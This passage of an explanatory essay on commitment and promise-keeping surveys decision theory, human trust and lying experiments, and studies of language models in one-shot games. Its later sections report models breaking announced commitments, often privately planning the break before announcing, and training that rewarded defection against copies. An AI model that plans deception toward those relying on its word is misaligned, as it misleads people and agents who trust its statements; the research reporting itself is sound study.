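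*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 reply about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes a gentler kind of commitment. Each side decides how much of a pie to demand before looking at the other's demand, and then punishes excessive demands in proportion. If both demand 51%, each first cuts the other back to 49%. Each then destroys half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so their disagreement destroys 6% of the pie. Under the same rule, the two systems with rival standards of fairness would end up with 16.7 and 33.3 units, wasting half of what they had to share but avoiding a war.

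Within days, the reply's author noticed what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could do better by giving in to any opponent who had become immovable before learning that the agent would give in. This exception can't have encouraged that opponent, but if agents commonly make it, they will again benefit from becoming immovable without finding out how others will respond, and the race resumes. The author still thought that proportional punishment might keep small clashes from turning into disasters.

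### Revising a commitment without giving in

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, tried to let agents reconsider without making their commitments worthless. They call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its plan whatever new possibilities it thinks of. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have given a new possibility at the outset, then follows the policy that would have been best from that starting point.

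Their example is a game of Chicken with the payoffs above, in which a predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and moves first. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will drive straight regardless, and drives straight if he foresees that she would swerve. Alice therefore commits to driving straight and expects to get 0. Then the predictor drives straight. It occurs to her only now that some predictors might be crazy, meaning they never swerve whatever she does.

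Suppose she now thinks she should originally have assigned probability c to meeting a crazy predictor. If she never swerves, she crashes only into crazy predictors and loses 10c on average. If she swerves whenever the predictor doesn't, she loses 1 every time, because normal predictors foresee this and don't swerve. Swerving is therefore the better policy when c is above 10%.

This c is lower than the probability she would reach by updating in the usual way. If she updated that way and was sure that a normal predictor would have swerved, she would conclude that this one was crazy, and she would swerve. Normal predictors would foresee this and never swerve for her. If she uses c instead, she holds firm as long as crazy predictors are rare enough.

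If c is above 10%, however, a normal predictor can still win by refusing to swerve, because its refusal makes Alice think of crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can both always prevent such exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by the agent's improved beliefs. They would rather accept the exploitation. If Alice had thought of crazy predictors from the start, she would have chosen the same policy, and normal predictors would have exploited it in the same way.

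Schmied suspected in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that the approach probably doesn't work. One worry is that it restarts the race in another form, because agents can behave outrageously to get others to make allowances for outrageous opponents. A single outrageous act shouldn't change c much, because c depends on how common such opponents should have seemed beforehand. But if only 1% of predictors are crazy and someone convinces Alice that she should have expected 20%, she adopts a policy that loses 1 each time instead of 0.1 on average.

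It isn't clear how Alice should choose c. Under one popular principle, reverse Bayesianism, she should keep the relative probabilities of the possibilities she already had in mind, but the principle doesn't determine how likely the new one is. Critics also argue that thinking of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Alice could have reserved some probability at the start for "something I haven't thought of". Many philosophers consider such catch-all propositions defective, and conclude that standard probability theory must be amended to handle new possibilities. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that no amendment is needed. A catch-all might have made Alice more cautious about committing, but she would still have to decide what to do once she learned what the new possibility was.

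### The price of an escape clause

Economists study a similar problem as a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. A government wants people to expect low inflation, because otherwise they will raise wages and prices in advance. Once people have set wages and prices, the government is tempted to let inflation rise, which boosts employment for a while. A strict rule would make its promise of low inflation credible but leave it unable to respond to a severe crisis.

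In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in which the government can override its central bank, but incurs a fixed penalty for doing so. The bank's policy stands in ordinary conditions, when overriding it isn't worth the penalty, but in extreme conditions the bank expects to be overridden and so gives way.

A simpler invented case, in which the government follows a rule directly, shows why the cost should be neither too low nor too high. Suppose the government gains 2 by breaking the rule unexpectedly in an ordinary year. One year in 20, there is a crisis in which it would lose 50 by keeping the rule. The public's trust is worth 10 a year times the probability that the government will keep the rule.

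| Cost of breaking the rule | When the government breaks it | Average value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year, so nobody trusts it | −1 |
| 5 | Only in a crisis | 9.25 |
| Unlimited | Never | 7.5 |

A fine that a large enough T can outweigh may therefore be better than an unbreakable rule. With this exception, people trust the government a little less, but it can avoid a rare disaster. The traveller's exception also has a small downside, since it costs his profit-seeking driver only $1 on average.

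Other people can exploit the exception, however. A company with large debts might exaggerate or cause a crisis, because inflation would let it repay its lenders in money that is worth less. With the figures above, the escape clause is better than the unbreakable rule only if the government uses it less than about one year in six. The traveller's exception has the same weakness, since an enemy of the driver could deprive her of the fare by threatening the traveller's life. An exception is safest when it depends on events that nobody can fake or cause for gain.

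Sometimes only the agent can tell whether an exception is justified. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos analysed this case in 2006. Their agent decides how to limit his future spending, knowing that he will have needs nobody else can observe and will also be tempted to overspend. An exception for genuine needs wouldn't help, because he could claim a need whenever he was tempted. They found that, under certain conditions, the best rule is to set a minimum level of saving and leave the agent free above it.

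Someone with an income of 100 might need to spend 60 in an ordinary year and 80 in an expensive one, and always be tempted to spend 15 more than he needs. If he must save at least 20, he overspends by 15 in ordinary years but has exactly enough in expensive ones. If he could never spend more than 60, he would be 20 short in expensive years. The savings rule depends only on how much he spends, which others can check, and not on his reasons. But a commitment to pay the driver "unless I later judge the stakes too high" would hardly bind the traveller, because he would be judging the stakes just when he wanted to keep his money.

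### Agreements signed before advanced AI

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that people could make only before an intelligence explosion, a period of dramatically faster AI progress. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining an overwhelming advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. The paper assumes that both countries value each tenfold increase equally, so each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agreed to share, each could have 5,000.

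The gains from such a deal shrink as the outcome becomes clearer. The paper measures them as what is left after each side gets the least it would accept. They fall from 9,800 units at even odds to 879 once one side has a 99% chance of winning. Waiting until everyone is wiser could therefore remove most of the reason to agree. But whichever country pulled ahead after signing could gain 5,000 units by breaking the agreement, and no higher authority could stop it. Forethought suggests the two countries might use AI systems to enforce the terms, but is unsure whether this would work.

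People may sign such deals before they are wise enough to do so, so the paper also suggests ways to void them. An impartial body could cancel a deal if one party had seriously misjudged it, given what could be known at the time. Courts already release people from some contracts made under duress or by mistake, though not for poor judgement alone. The parties could also agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether their deal was poorly conceived.

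These mechanisms are meant to correct mistakes without excusing bad luck. A country could not get out of the agreement merely because it had won the race, since both sides knew when they signed that either might win. It might get out if it had badly miscalculated its chances. A possibility nobody had thought of is harder to classify, because people could disagree about whether it was knowable.

The country that pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim that it had made a mistake. But the deal could still be worth making even if the voiding clause were unreliable. Under the paper's assumptions, if the clause wrongly released the winner half the time, each side would still value the agreement as much as a guaranteed payoff of about 700 units, compared with 100 for no agreement. A clause that favoured one country would be much harder to accept, because the other might give up its own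 chance of winning and get little protection in return.

Other safeguards don't require anyone to judge why a party wants to leave. For deals between individuals, Forethought suggests a cap on how much of their future resources people can commit, such as 10%, which limits the damage from any mistake. Countries could give their agreements an expiry date or schedule a review, like the 30-year review in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. But whichever country was stronger at that point would demand better terms, so both might race for advantage as the date approached.

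## Do people keep their word when breaking it pays more?

Economists can recreate much of the hitchhiker's problem in a laboratory. One person decides whether to trust another, who can then gain by betraying that trust. In most experiments on promises, that gain is a few dollars and never changes, so the evidence on what happens as the temptation T grows comes mainly from game shows and studies of lying.

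### Promises with four dollars at stake

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg paired strangers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to play a game once. The first player could take a safe payoff for both of them or trust the second player. If she trusted him, he could either keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave her $12 unless it came up one. T was therefore always $4. If she got nothing after trusting him, she never learned whether he had kept the $14 or rolled a one.

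In some sessions, the second player could first write her a message. If he rolls, trusting him earns her $10 on average. She therefore gains by trusting him only if he is at least 50% likely to roll when her safe payoff is $5, or at least 70% likely when it is $7.

| Safe payoff | Share of rollers that makes trust pay | Share who rolled without messages | Share who rolled when they could write | Share who rolled after promising to |
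|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | 44% | 67% | 75% |
| $7 | 70% | 25% | 49% | 83% |

At either safe payoff, trusting a stranger earned less on average than taking the safe payoff when there were no messages, but more when the stranger had promised to roll. Some of those who promised would probably have rolled anyway, but that can't explain the whole effect, because letting second players write messages raised the share of all second players who rolled by more than 20 percentage points. Messages from the first player made no such difference. Second players also rolled less often when the safe payoff was $7, although T was the same, so the size of the temptation wasn't the only thing that affected their choice.

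The second players may have wanted to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this by repeating the experiment under a double-blind procedure, and the results were statistically indistinguishable. The form of the promise matters more. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let people only send or withhold a ready-made promise, which was much less effective than a message in their own words. Yudkowsky's traveller, who only answers "Yes", is closer to someone sending the ready-made promise.

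Charness and Dufwenberg explain promise-keeping by guilt at letting someone down. Let L be what the first player loses on average if the second player doesn't roll, which is $10 here. Let τ be how likely he thinks she considered it that he would roll, and γ his sensitivity to guilt. He rolls if

γτL > T.

On this account, a promise works by raising τ, because he knows that she now expects more of him. In every version of the game, second players who rolled thought their partners expected it more. But they may simply have assumed that others could predict what they would do.

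*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the effect of having made a promise from the effect of the other person's expectations. Vanberg had 192 students in Jena exchange short messages in pairs. A computer then chose one student in each pair to make the second player's decision, with the same payoffs in euros. Half of those deciding then got new partners. They knew about the switch and could read any promise their new partner had received from someone else. The new partners didn't know about the switch, so they expected as much as if their original partners were deciding.

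Students who had promised to roll and kept the same partner rolled 73% of the time. Those who had promised but were then paired with someone who had received a promise from another student rolled 54% of the time, about as often as students who had promised nothing. Both groups of promisers had similar beliefs about how much their partners expected them to roll. People apparently wanted to keep their own promises to the people they had made them to, rather than to avoid disappointing whoever was relying on them. Vanberg points out that guilt may still be the motive, if people feel guilty about breaking an obligation. However, the temptation was tiny. Breaking a promise gained a student €4 in every round, but only one round in eight counted for payment, so it was worth 50 cents on average.

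A promise may bind someone even when nobody receives it. In a trust game described in *Promises as commitments*, the experimenters replaced half of the messages with blank sheets. People who had written a promise were more trustworthy than people who hadn't, even when the promise never arrived. This could mean that writing a promise commits the writer, or that trustworthy people are more likely to write one.

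These players all acted within minutes of promising, while their good intentions were fresh. *Trust and Promises over Time* found that messages still raised trustworthiness when people made their choices three weeks later, a much longer delay than the traveller's drive to town.

### Splitting or stealing a jackpot

The British game show *Golden Balls* put far more money at stake. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that contestant got everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. They could talk before choosing, and many promised to split. Stealing gained a contestant an extra half of the jackpot if the other split, and nothing if the other stole.

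In *Split or Steal?* (2012), van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler analysed the choices of 574 contestants. The jackpots ranged from £2.85 to £100,150, with a median of £4,300. Their size depended mainly on which balls came out of a machine, so the temptation varied by luck, which makes this much better evidence about large T than the laboratory games. Overall, 53% of contestants split. The rate was 73% for jackpots up to £500 and about 45% for medium and large ones, and the researchers could not rule out that the rate was flat above £1,500. In the game with the largest jackpot, one contestant stole the £100,150 from a man who had chosen to split.

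The guilt formula may explain why the rate levels off. When the other contestant splits, the thief gains exactly what the victim loses, so T equals L for any jackpot. A contestant who feels guilt in proportion to the harm he does would therefore make the same choice at £2,000 as at £50,000. But the wish not to look greedy on television need not grow with the jackpot, so it could stop a contestant from stealing a few hundred pounds and make little difference to larger sums. The researchers likewise suspected that contestants cooperated for small jackpots to look good.

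Whether contestants treated a sum as small depended on how much they might have played for. They treated several hundred pounds as trivial, though it was about a week's pay at the time. In the early episodes, when contestants had not yet seen the show, doubling the largest jackpot they could have played for raised their estimated chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points. Someone's record with sums he considers small may therefore be weak evidence of how he would act with a sum he considers serious.

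Earlier studies of game shows found, by contrast, that cooperation hardly changed with the stakes on the American show *Friend or Foe*, where jackpots averaged about $3,500, and rose with them on a Dutch show. Contestants on those shows won their jackpots by answering quiz questions, so those who played for more may have differed in education or income from those who played for less. *Golden Balls* largely avoids that problem, though only 38 of its contestants played for more than £50,000.

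An explicit promise predicted a contestant's choice better than anything else. Just over half of contestants made one, and they were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than the others. If that gap applied to everyone, roughly two thirds of those who promised kept their word. The estimate is an average over all jackpots, so it doesn't show whether people broke promises more often as the jackpot grew. Splitting also isn't always a sacrifice, because a contestant who expects the other to steal loses nothing by splitting and looks generous to millions of viewers.

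The wording of a promise can help distinguish honest people from dishonest ones. Some people who plan to steal may dislike telling an outright lie, so they choose words they can later defend as true, such as "You can trust me", which doesn't mention splitting, or "I'll split if you will", which is conditional. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh et al., 2019) sorted contestants' statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. Contestants whose statements were implicit or conditional were less likely to cooperate. A driver might therefore benefit from insisting that the traveller say plainly that he will pay, though only until travellers who plan to cheat learn to say it too.

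### Does a larger gain make people less honest?

Researchers have tested many more people for lying than for promise-keeping. In a common experiment, a participant privately rolls a die, or does something similar, and is paid the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, but the average shows how much a group lies. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid $1 per spot, honest reports would average $3.50 and always reporting a six would earn $6, so people would collect about $4.10 on average.

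Abeler and colleagues found that larger payments made little difference across studies, but the largest were only around $50. They concluded from further experiments that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The desire to be seen as honest could hide the effect of a larger temptation, because reporting the best possible roll for a large prize looks suspicious.

Kajackaite and Gneezy tested this in *Incentives and Cheating* (2017) by varying both the payment and the risk of exposure. In one version, people reported a private die roll and might have worried that somebody could check it. Raising the payment did not make them lie more. In the other version, each person first thought of a number and later reported whether the die had matched it. The number existed only in the person's head, so no one could expose a lie, and people lied more when the payment was higher. This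 suggests that some people in the first version were probably honest partly because they feared being caught. A traveller alone at a cash machine has less reason to fear that.

The best-known field experiment seems to show that people become more honest when dishonesty would pay more. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% of the time when it held about $13. In three countries the researchers also tried about $94, and the rate there rose from 46% with no money to 61% with $13 and 72% with $94.

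The employees had promised nothing, but the result shows that T can rise without making betrayal more attractive overall. The more money an employee could keep, the more the owner would lose. If the guilt of taking an extra dollar outweighs the dollar's value to someone, adding money to the wallet gives him more reason to return it. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet felt more like stealing when it held more money.

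An experiment has to vary T and L separately to show whether the harm to the victim is what restrains people. Gneezy did this in *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), where one player could mislead a second about which of two options would pay the second player more.

| What the liar gains | What the victim loses | Share who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

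People lied less when lying did more harm for the same gain. When the harm stayed at $10 and the gain rose from $1 to $10, the share of liars tripled. The guilt formula correctly predicts the direction of both changes, but it also implies that the first and last rows should match, since T equals L in both. More people lied in the last row, so a larger gain seems to make lying somewhat more likely even when the harm rises by the same amount.

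For the hitchhiker, the difference between gain and harm is crucial. If he keeps his fare, he gains what the driver loses, as in *Golden Balls*. If the driver's enemy offers him $50 million to keep it, he gains $50,001,000 and she still loses only $1,000. By the guilt formula, a second player in Charness and Dufwenberg's game rolls if γτ is above 0.4, but the hitchhiker would need a γτ of more than 50,000 to turn down the enemy's offer. The wallet results therefore give no reason to expect people to refuse bribes and windfalls, where the temptation can grow without limit while the harm stays the same. A bribe of that size is also far outside the range of these experiments.

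### Can people tell who will keep a promise?

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had small groups of strangers talk for up to half an hour. Each person then played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others for a few dollars and predicted what each would do. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) was fixed. About three quarters of the players cooperated. Among players whose partners expected them to cooperate, about four in five did. Among those whose partners expected them to defect, more than half defected, at least twice the overall defection rate.

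Later evidence is less encouraging. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven showed people clips from the Dutch game show and asked how likely each contestant was to cooperate. Van den Assem and colleagues report that the average estimate was only seven percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who didn't. Contestants on *Golden Balls* had an advantage over these viewers because they could ask each other questions, but they were no more likely to split with someone who had promised to, even though promises were the best available clue. They may not have cared about matching the other person's choice, but van den Assem and colleagues think it more likely that they failed to predict it. Lies that a contestant had told earlier in the show didn't predict whether he would steal either.

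The driver's task is most like judging whether someone is lying. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) pooled results from more than 24,000 people and found that they were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. Yudkowsky and Soares gave their driver an accuracy of 99%.

Still, being a payer can be worthwhile even when others judge character poorly. The next table applies the earlier limit on the fare, given as a share of what the traveller's life is worth to him. It counts cooperators in the experiments as payers and defectors as refusers. The figures for conversation are rough estimates from the rates above.

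| What the driver goes by | Payers she picks up | Refusers she picks up | Highest fare worth promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether he promised in his own words, as in Charness and Dufwenberg's game | 73% | 26% | 0.65 |
| Half an hour's conversation, as in Frank and colleagues' experiment | about 90% | about 60% | about 0.3 |
| Ordinary skill at spotting lies | 61% | 53% | 0.13 |

With a life worth $1,000,000, even the last driver makes it worthwhile to commit to any fare up to about $130,000.

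Such weak evidence helps the driver much less. She needs a 20% chance of payment to cover the cost of her trip, as before. Suppose T is so large that only one traveller in ten would pay. If a man seems sincere, ordinary skill at spotting lies raises her estimate that he will pay from 10% to about 11%, so she drives on. To reach 20%, she would have to be 2.25 times as likely to believe a traveller who would pay as one who would not.

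The promises in Charness and Dufwenberg's game would pass that test, since players who rolled were nearly three times as likely to have made one as players who didn't. But most of the players who were going to keep the $14 made no promise, because they had only a few dollars to gain by making one. A man dying of thirst in the desert will promise whatever the driver asks, whether or not he means to pay, so his promise would not help her tell whether he will.

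## Do AI systems act on the decision theory they endorse?

Researchers can put the same question to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, thousands of times, whereas the driver sees each traveller only once. Some researchers have asked models which decision theory is correct, and others have given models a promise and a reason to break it. The two groups have mostly tested different models, so it is hard to compare what a model endorses with what it does.

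### Which theory models endorse

A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a test called DTBench. It covers problems like Newcomb's, where an agent's decision gives information about how similar agents behave. According to Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, the test contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

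*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, gets 98% of DTBench's capability questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing. This score makes up 20% of the index. Another 60% comes from a test of how well models judge arguments in fields such as philosophy, and the last 20% from a test of consistency, such as whether a model ever considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. The best model scored 73.6 on the whole index, where the estimated ceiling is about 91, so models still have more trouble judging arguments and staying consistent than working out what a decision theory recommends. The index leaves out the attitude questions, which have no objectively correct answers, so a model could get full marks whichever theory it favoured.

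Models with higher capability scores tend to reject CDT more often on the attitude questions. The cause is unclear. Stronger models may be better at following the arguments against CDT, or they may have learned more from the forum discussions where people developed UDT and FDT.

The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that two of the latest models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred FDT in all 100 samples when asked directly. Fable often added that it favoured the whole family of theories popular on LessWrong, the internet forum where UDT began.

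These answers show that a model can apply the theories and that it reliably prefers one of them when asked in a particular way, but not that it would pay the driver. DTBench classifies each attitude answer by whether it agrees with EDT, CDT, both or neither. A model that sides with EDT has not endorsed paying, because followers of EDT also keep the fare. A model that names FDT comes closer to endorsing it, but the model gives up nothing by answering that way, so T is zero.

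### Keeping an assigned promise

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games that each model played only once. In every scenario, they told the model the rules, the action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced. The model then chose its actual action in private. The nine included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but not the two models that always named FDT.

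On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29% for the smaller of two Qwen models, made by Alibaba, to 68% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The average overstates how often models gave in to temptation, because everybody would want some of the announcements broken. In one scenario, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish between them, leaving them all with nothing. The model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the others have announced four each, for a total of ten. By catching one fish instead of two, the model saves the lake and still gets a fish. When models could gain by breaking an announcement without harming the group, they did so 72.9% of the time. When they could gain only at the group's expense, which is the case that resembles keeping the driver's fare, they did so 38.4% of the time.

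Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models, instead of letting the models make their own, so that every model would face the same choices. They argued that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably also break one it had made itself. Evidence from people gives some reason to doubt this. In Vanberg's experiment, students were much more likely to keep a promise they had made themselves than one somebody else had made to their partner.

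The prompts also told the models to maximise their payout and didn't tell them to keep their word, so a model that broke every unprofitable promise was following its instructions. A second model graded the players' explanations of their choices. It found that when players broke an announcement, their explanations didn't mention it about half the time. In those cases, the player may not have weighed the promise against the gain at all, although it may have considered things that it left out of its explanation.

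Removing the instruction to maximise does not make models reliable. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, gave nine older models no explicit goal. In one of their three stories, the model had signed a contract with a business partner to report its earnings truthfully but could gain by underreporting them. The other two stories concerned privacy and pollution. Averaged over all three, the models chose the ethical act 8% to 76% of the time, compared with 0% to 34% when the same games had no story. The moral setting made every model more cooperative, but none cooperated consistently. The averages don't separate the contract story from the other two.

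### Did a larger gain lead to more broken promises?

For each scenario, Shi and colleagues calculated T, the amount the model could gain by breaking its announcement if the other players kept theirs. They did not report whether models broke more announcements when T was larger, though one of their games provides partial evidence.

In this game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally. With three players, each token a player contributes returns only half a token to them. A player who announced they would contribute one token therefore gains 0.5 tokens by contributing nothing, and a player who announced five gains 2.5.

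A player who never contributes breaks five out of six announcements, or 83%, because he keeps only the announcement to contribute zero. Four of the nine models had exactly this rate when there were three players. The smaller Qwen model kept every announcement in this game. For these five models, the size of the gain from breaking an announcement made no difference, though it ranged only from half a token to two and a half. The other four broke between 36% and 50% of their announcements, and they may have been more likely to break the larger ones.

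T also depends on the number of players. With five players instead of three, a player gets back 0.3 of each token they contribute, so T rises from 0.5 to 0.7 for each token announced. The nine models broke an average of 56% of their announcements with three players and 54% with five. This is weak evidence that temptation doesn't matter, because T rose by a small amount, 0.2 tokens, and the group size also changed.

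The results also don't show that the models fell short of FDT. Nobody in these games predicted what the model would do and rewarded it for being reliable. The other players had already made their announcements, and the model would never meet them again. An agent following FDT would have had no more reason to keep these promises than one following CDT, unless it thought the other players reasoned just as it did. To tell whether a model follows FDT or CDT, researchers would need a game with a predictor like the driver.

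### Plans, announcements and acts

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models made their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted in private, so the researchers could tell whether a model had planned to break its word before giving it. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

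When all five players were the same model, how often it broke its announcements depended heavily on the game, so a good record in one game did not reliably predict its behavior in another. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but only 15% in one where everybody's reward depended on whoever made the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the effort game and 62% in a game where at least one player had to volunteer to give something up. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99%.

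In the games where the models broke their announcements most often, they had planned more than 90% of those breaks in advance, according to their private plans. They resemble a traveller who promises in the desert to pay for a ride while already planning to keep the money, rather than one who changes his mind in town. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5% of its breaks. Shi and colleagues warn that the plans are also text the model generated, and may not reflect what produced its choice.

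How often a model breaks its word is also a poor guide to how well others do when they play with it. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally, and each can order a cheap dish or an expensive one. If all five order the cheap dish, each gets a payoff of 3. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.8 and lowers each other diner's payoff by 1.2. If everyone switches, each gets only 2. Groups of Llama players broke 98% of their announcements and still averaged 2.99, because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Groups of GPT-5.2 players broke almost as many and averaged 2.00, because they all ordered the expensive dish.

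A falling rate of broken promises can also mislead, because agents may have stopped promising to cooperate rather than started cooperating. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played the restaurant game together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were keeping their word, but only because they now announced the expensive dish before ordering it.

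Llama did badly when it played with other models because it acted as though their announcements were binding. When the other models announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, and they then ordered the expensive one. A single Llama player that announced first among four Claude players averaged 0.02 a round, while each Claude player averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

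The payoffs in each game stayed the same from round to round, so the study shows how behavior changes with experience and the choice of partner, but not how it changes as T grows.

### Multiplying the payoffs

Two other studies did change the stakes, by multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number. The players could not communicate and made no promises, so the studies tested cooperation in general rather than whether players keep their commitments.

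Both studies started from the same game, in which two copies of a model play ten rounds and try to keep their penalties low. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2. A player who betrays a cooperator lowers its own penalty to 0 and raises the other's to 10, so T is 2 and the harm to the victim is 8. Multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 raises T to 2,000 and the harm to 8,000. Under standard game theory, this should make no difference, because only the units change. Under the guilt formula from the experiments on promises, it should also make no difference, because T and the harm grow in proportion.

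*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large became more selfish as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten multipliers between 0.01 and 1,000, with five newer models and prompts in five languages. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rate of cooperation across the ten multipliers.

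| Model | Lowest rate of cooperation | Highest rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The size of the payoffs clearly affected the models' choices, but not in the way temptation would. Grok, the most sensitive model, mostly betrayed its partner when the payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. The largest changes came at the low end of the range. As the multiplier rose from 1 to 1,000, and T rose with it, the five models showed no common pattern.

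Some of the effect may come from models misreading the game. Han and colleagues told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at larger stakes too. The researchers do not explain this. Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku mistakenly tried to maximize its penalties when it played in Vietnamese for the smallest stakes.

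A larger number in a prompt is also probably not a larger temptation. The contestant on *Golden Balls* who stole £100,150 could spend the money, but a model that avoids a penalty of 2,000 gets nothing it can use afterwards. The penalty matters to the model only because the prompt tells it to keep penalties low. If it treats any reduction as a success, it has no more reason to betray its partner to cut its penalty by 2,000 than by 2.

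### How training can reward breaking a commitment

Models acquire their dispositions largely through training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score depends on a forecast of the model's behaviour, or on what its copies do, this method can steer the model away from the highest-scoring policy.

Suppose someone trains a model on the hitchhiker's problem, where rescue from the desert saves a life worth $1,000,000 and the fare, due in town, is $1,000. The driver can tell how likely the model is to pay, but not what it will do on a particular trip, and she gives it a lift with that same probability. Among the trips that reach town, refusing to pay scores $1,000,000 and paying scores $999,000, so training makes refusal more likely. Each step towards refusal also makes a lift less likely, which lowers the model's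 average score. As its chance of paying falls from 90% to 10%, that average drops from $899,190 to $99,990.

A learner that keeps trying alternatives can settle only on a policy whose acts score best given that the learner already has that policy, even if a different policy would score much better overall. It can therefore get stuck with an inferior policy, like an agent who reconsiders one situation at a time. In this example, the model must settle on refusing to pay, because paying always scores worse than refusing once it is in town. The result would be different if the driver could foresee what the model would do on each trip. She would rescue it only on the trips where it was going to pay, so paying would score $999,000 and refusing would score nothing.

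The research note on Kimi tested whether training of this kind also changes the decision theory a model endorses. Kimi K2.6, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it, and the prompt explains that the other stallholder is the same model reading the same instructions. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that one gets 2 and the other loses 1.

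At each step of training, Kimi gave 16 answers to each of 32 such prompts. The researchers scored each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If 8 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −0.07, while each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore favours defection. But the group's average score equals the share that cooperates, so it falls from 1 to 0 as the model goes from always cooperating to always defecting.

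The scoring treats each answer as independent of the others, as CDT does. If all the copies had been certain to give the same answer, cooperating would have scored 1 and defecting 0, so the same method would have rewarded cooperation.

### What happened to Kimi's views

Training that rewarded Kimi only for its choices in particular games also changed its answers to abstract questions about which decision theory is right. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory, measured over 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

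One of those questions is whether the model agrees more with EDT or with CDT, given a survey in which LessWrong users favoured taking one box over taking two by about nine to one. Kimi chose CDT 12% of the time before training and 25% afterwards.

Kimi's new views depended on how the researchers worded the question. Before training, Kimi never answered yes when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. After training, it answered yes 18 times out of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after training. Most LessWrong users recommend cooperating, so its answers after training are hard to reconcile. A hundred identical answers to one question, like those in favour of FDT, may therefore reveal little about how a model would answer a slightly different one.

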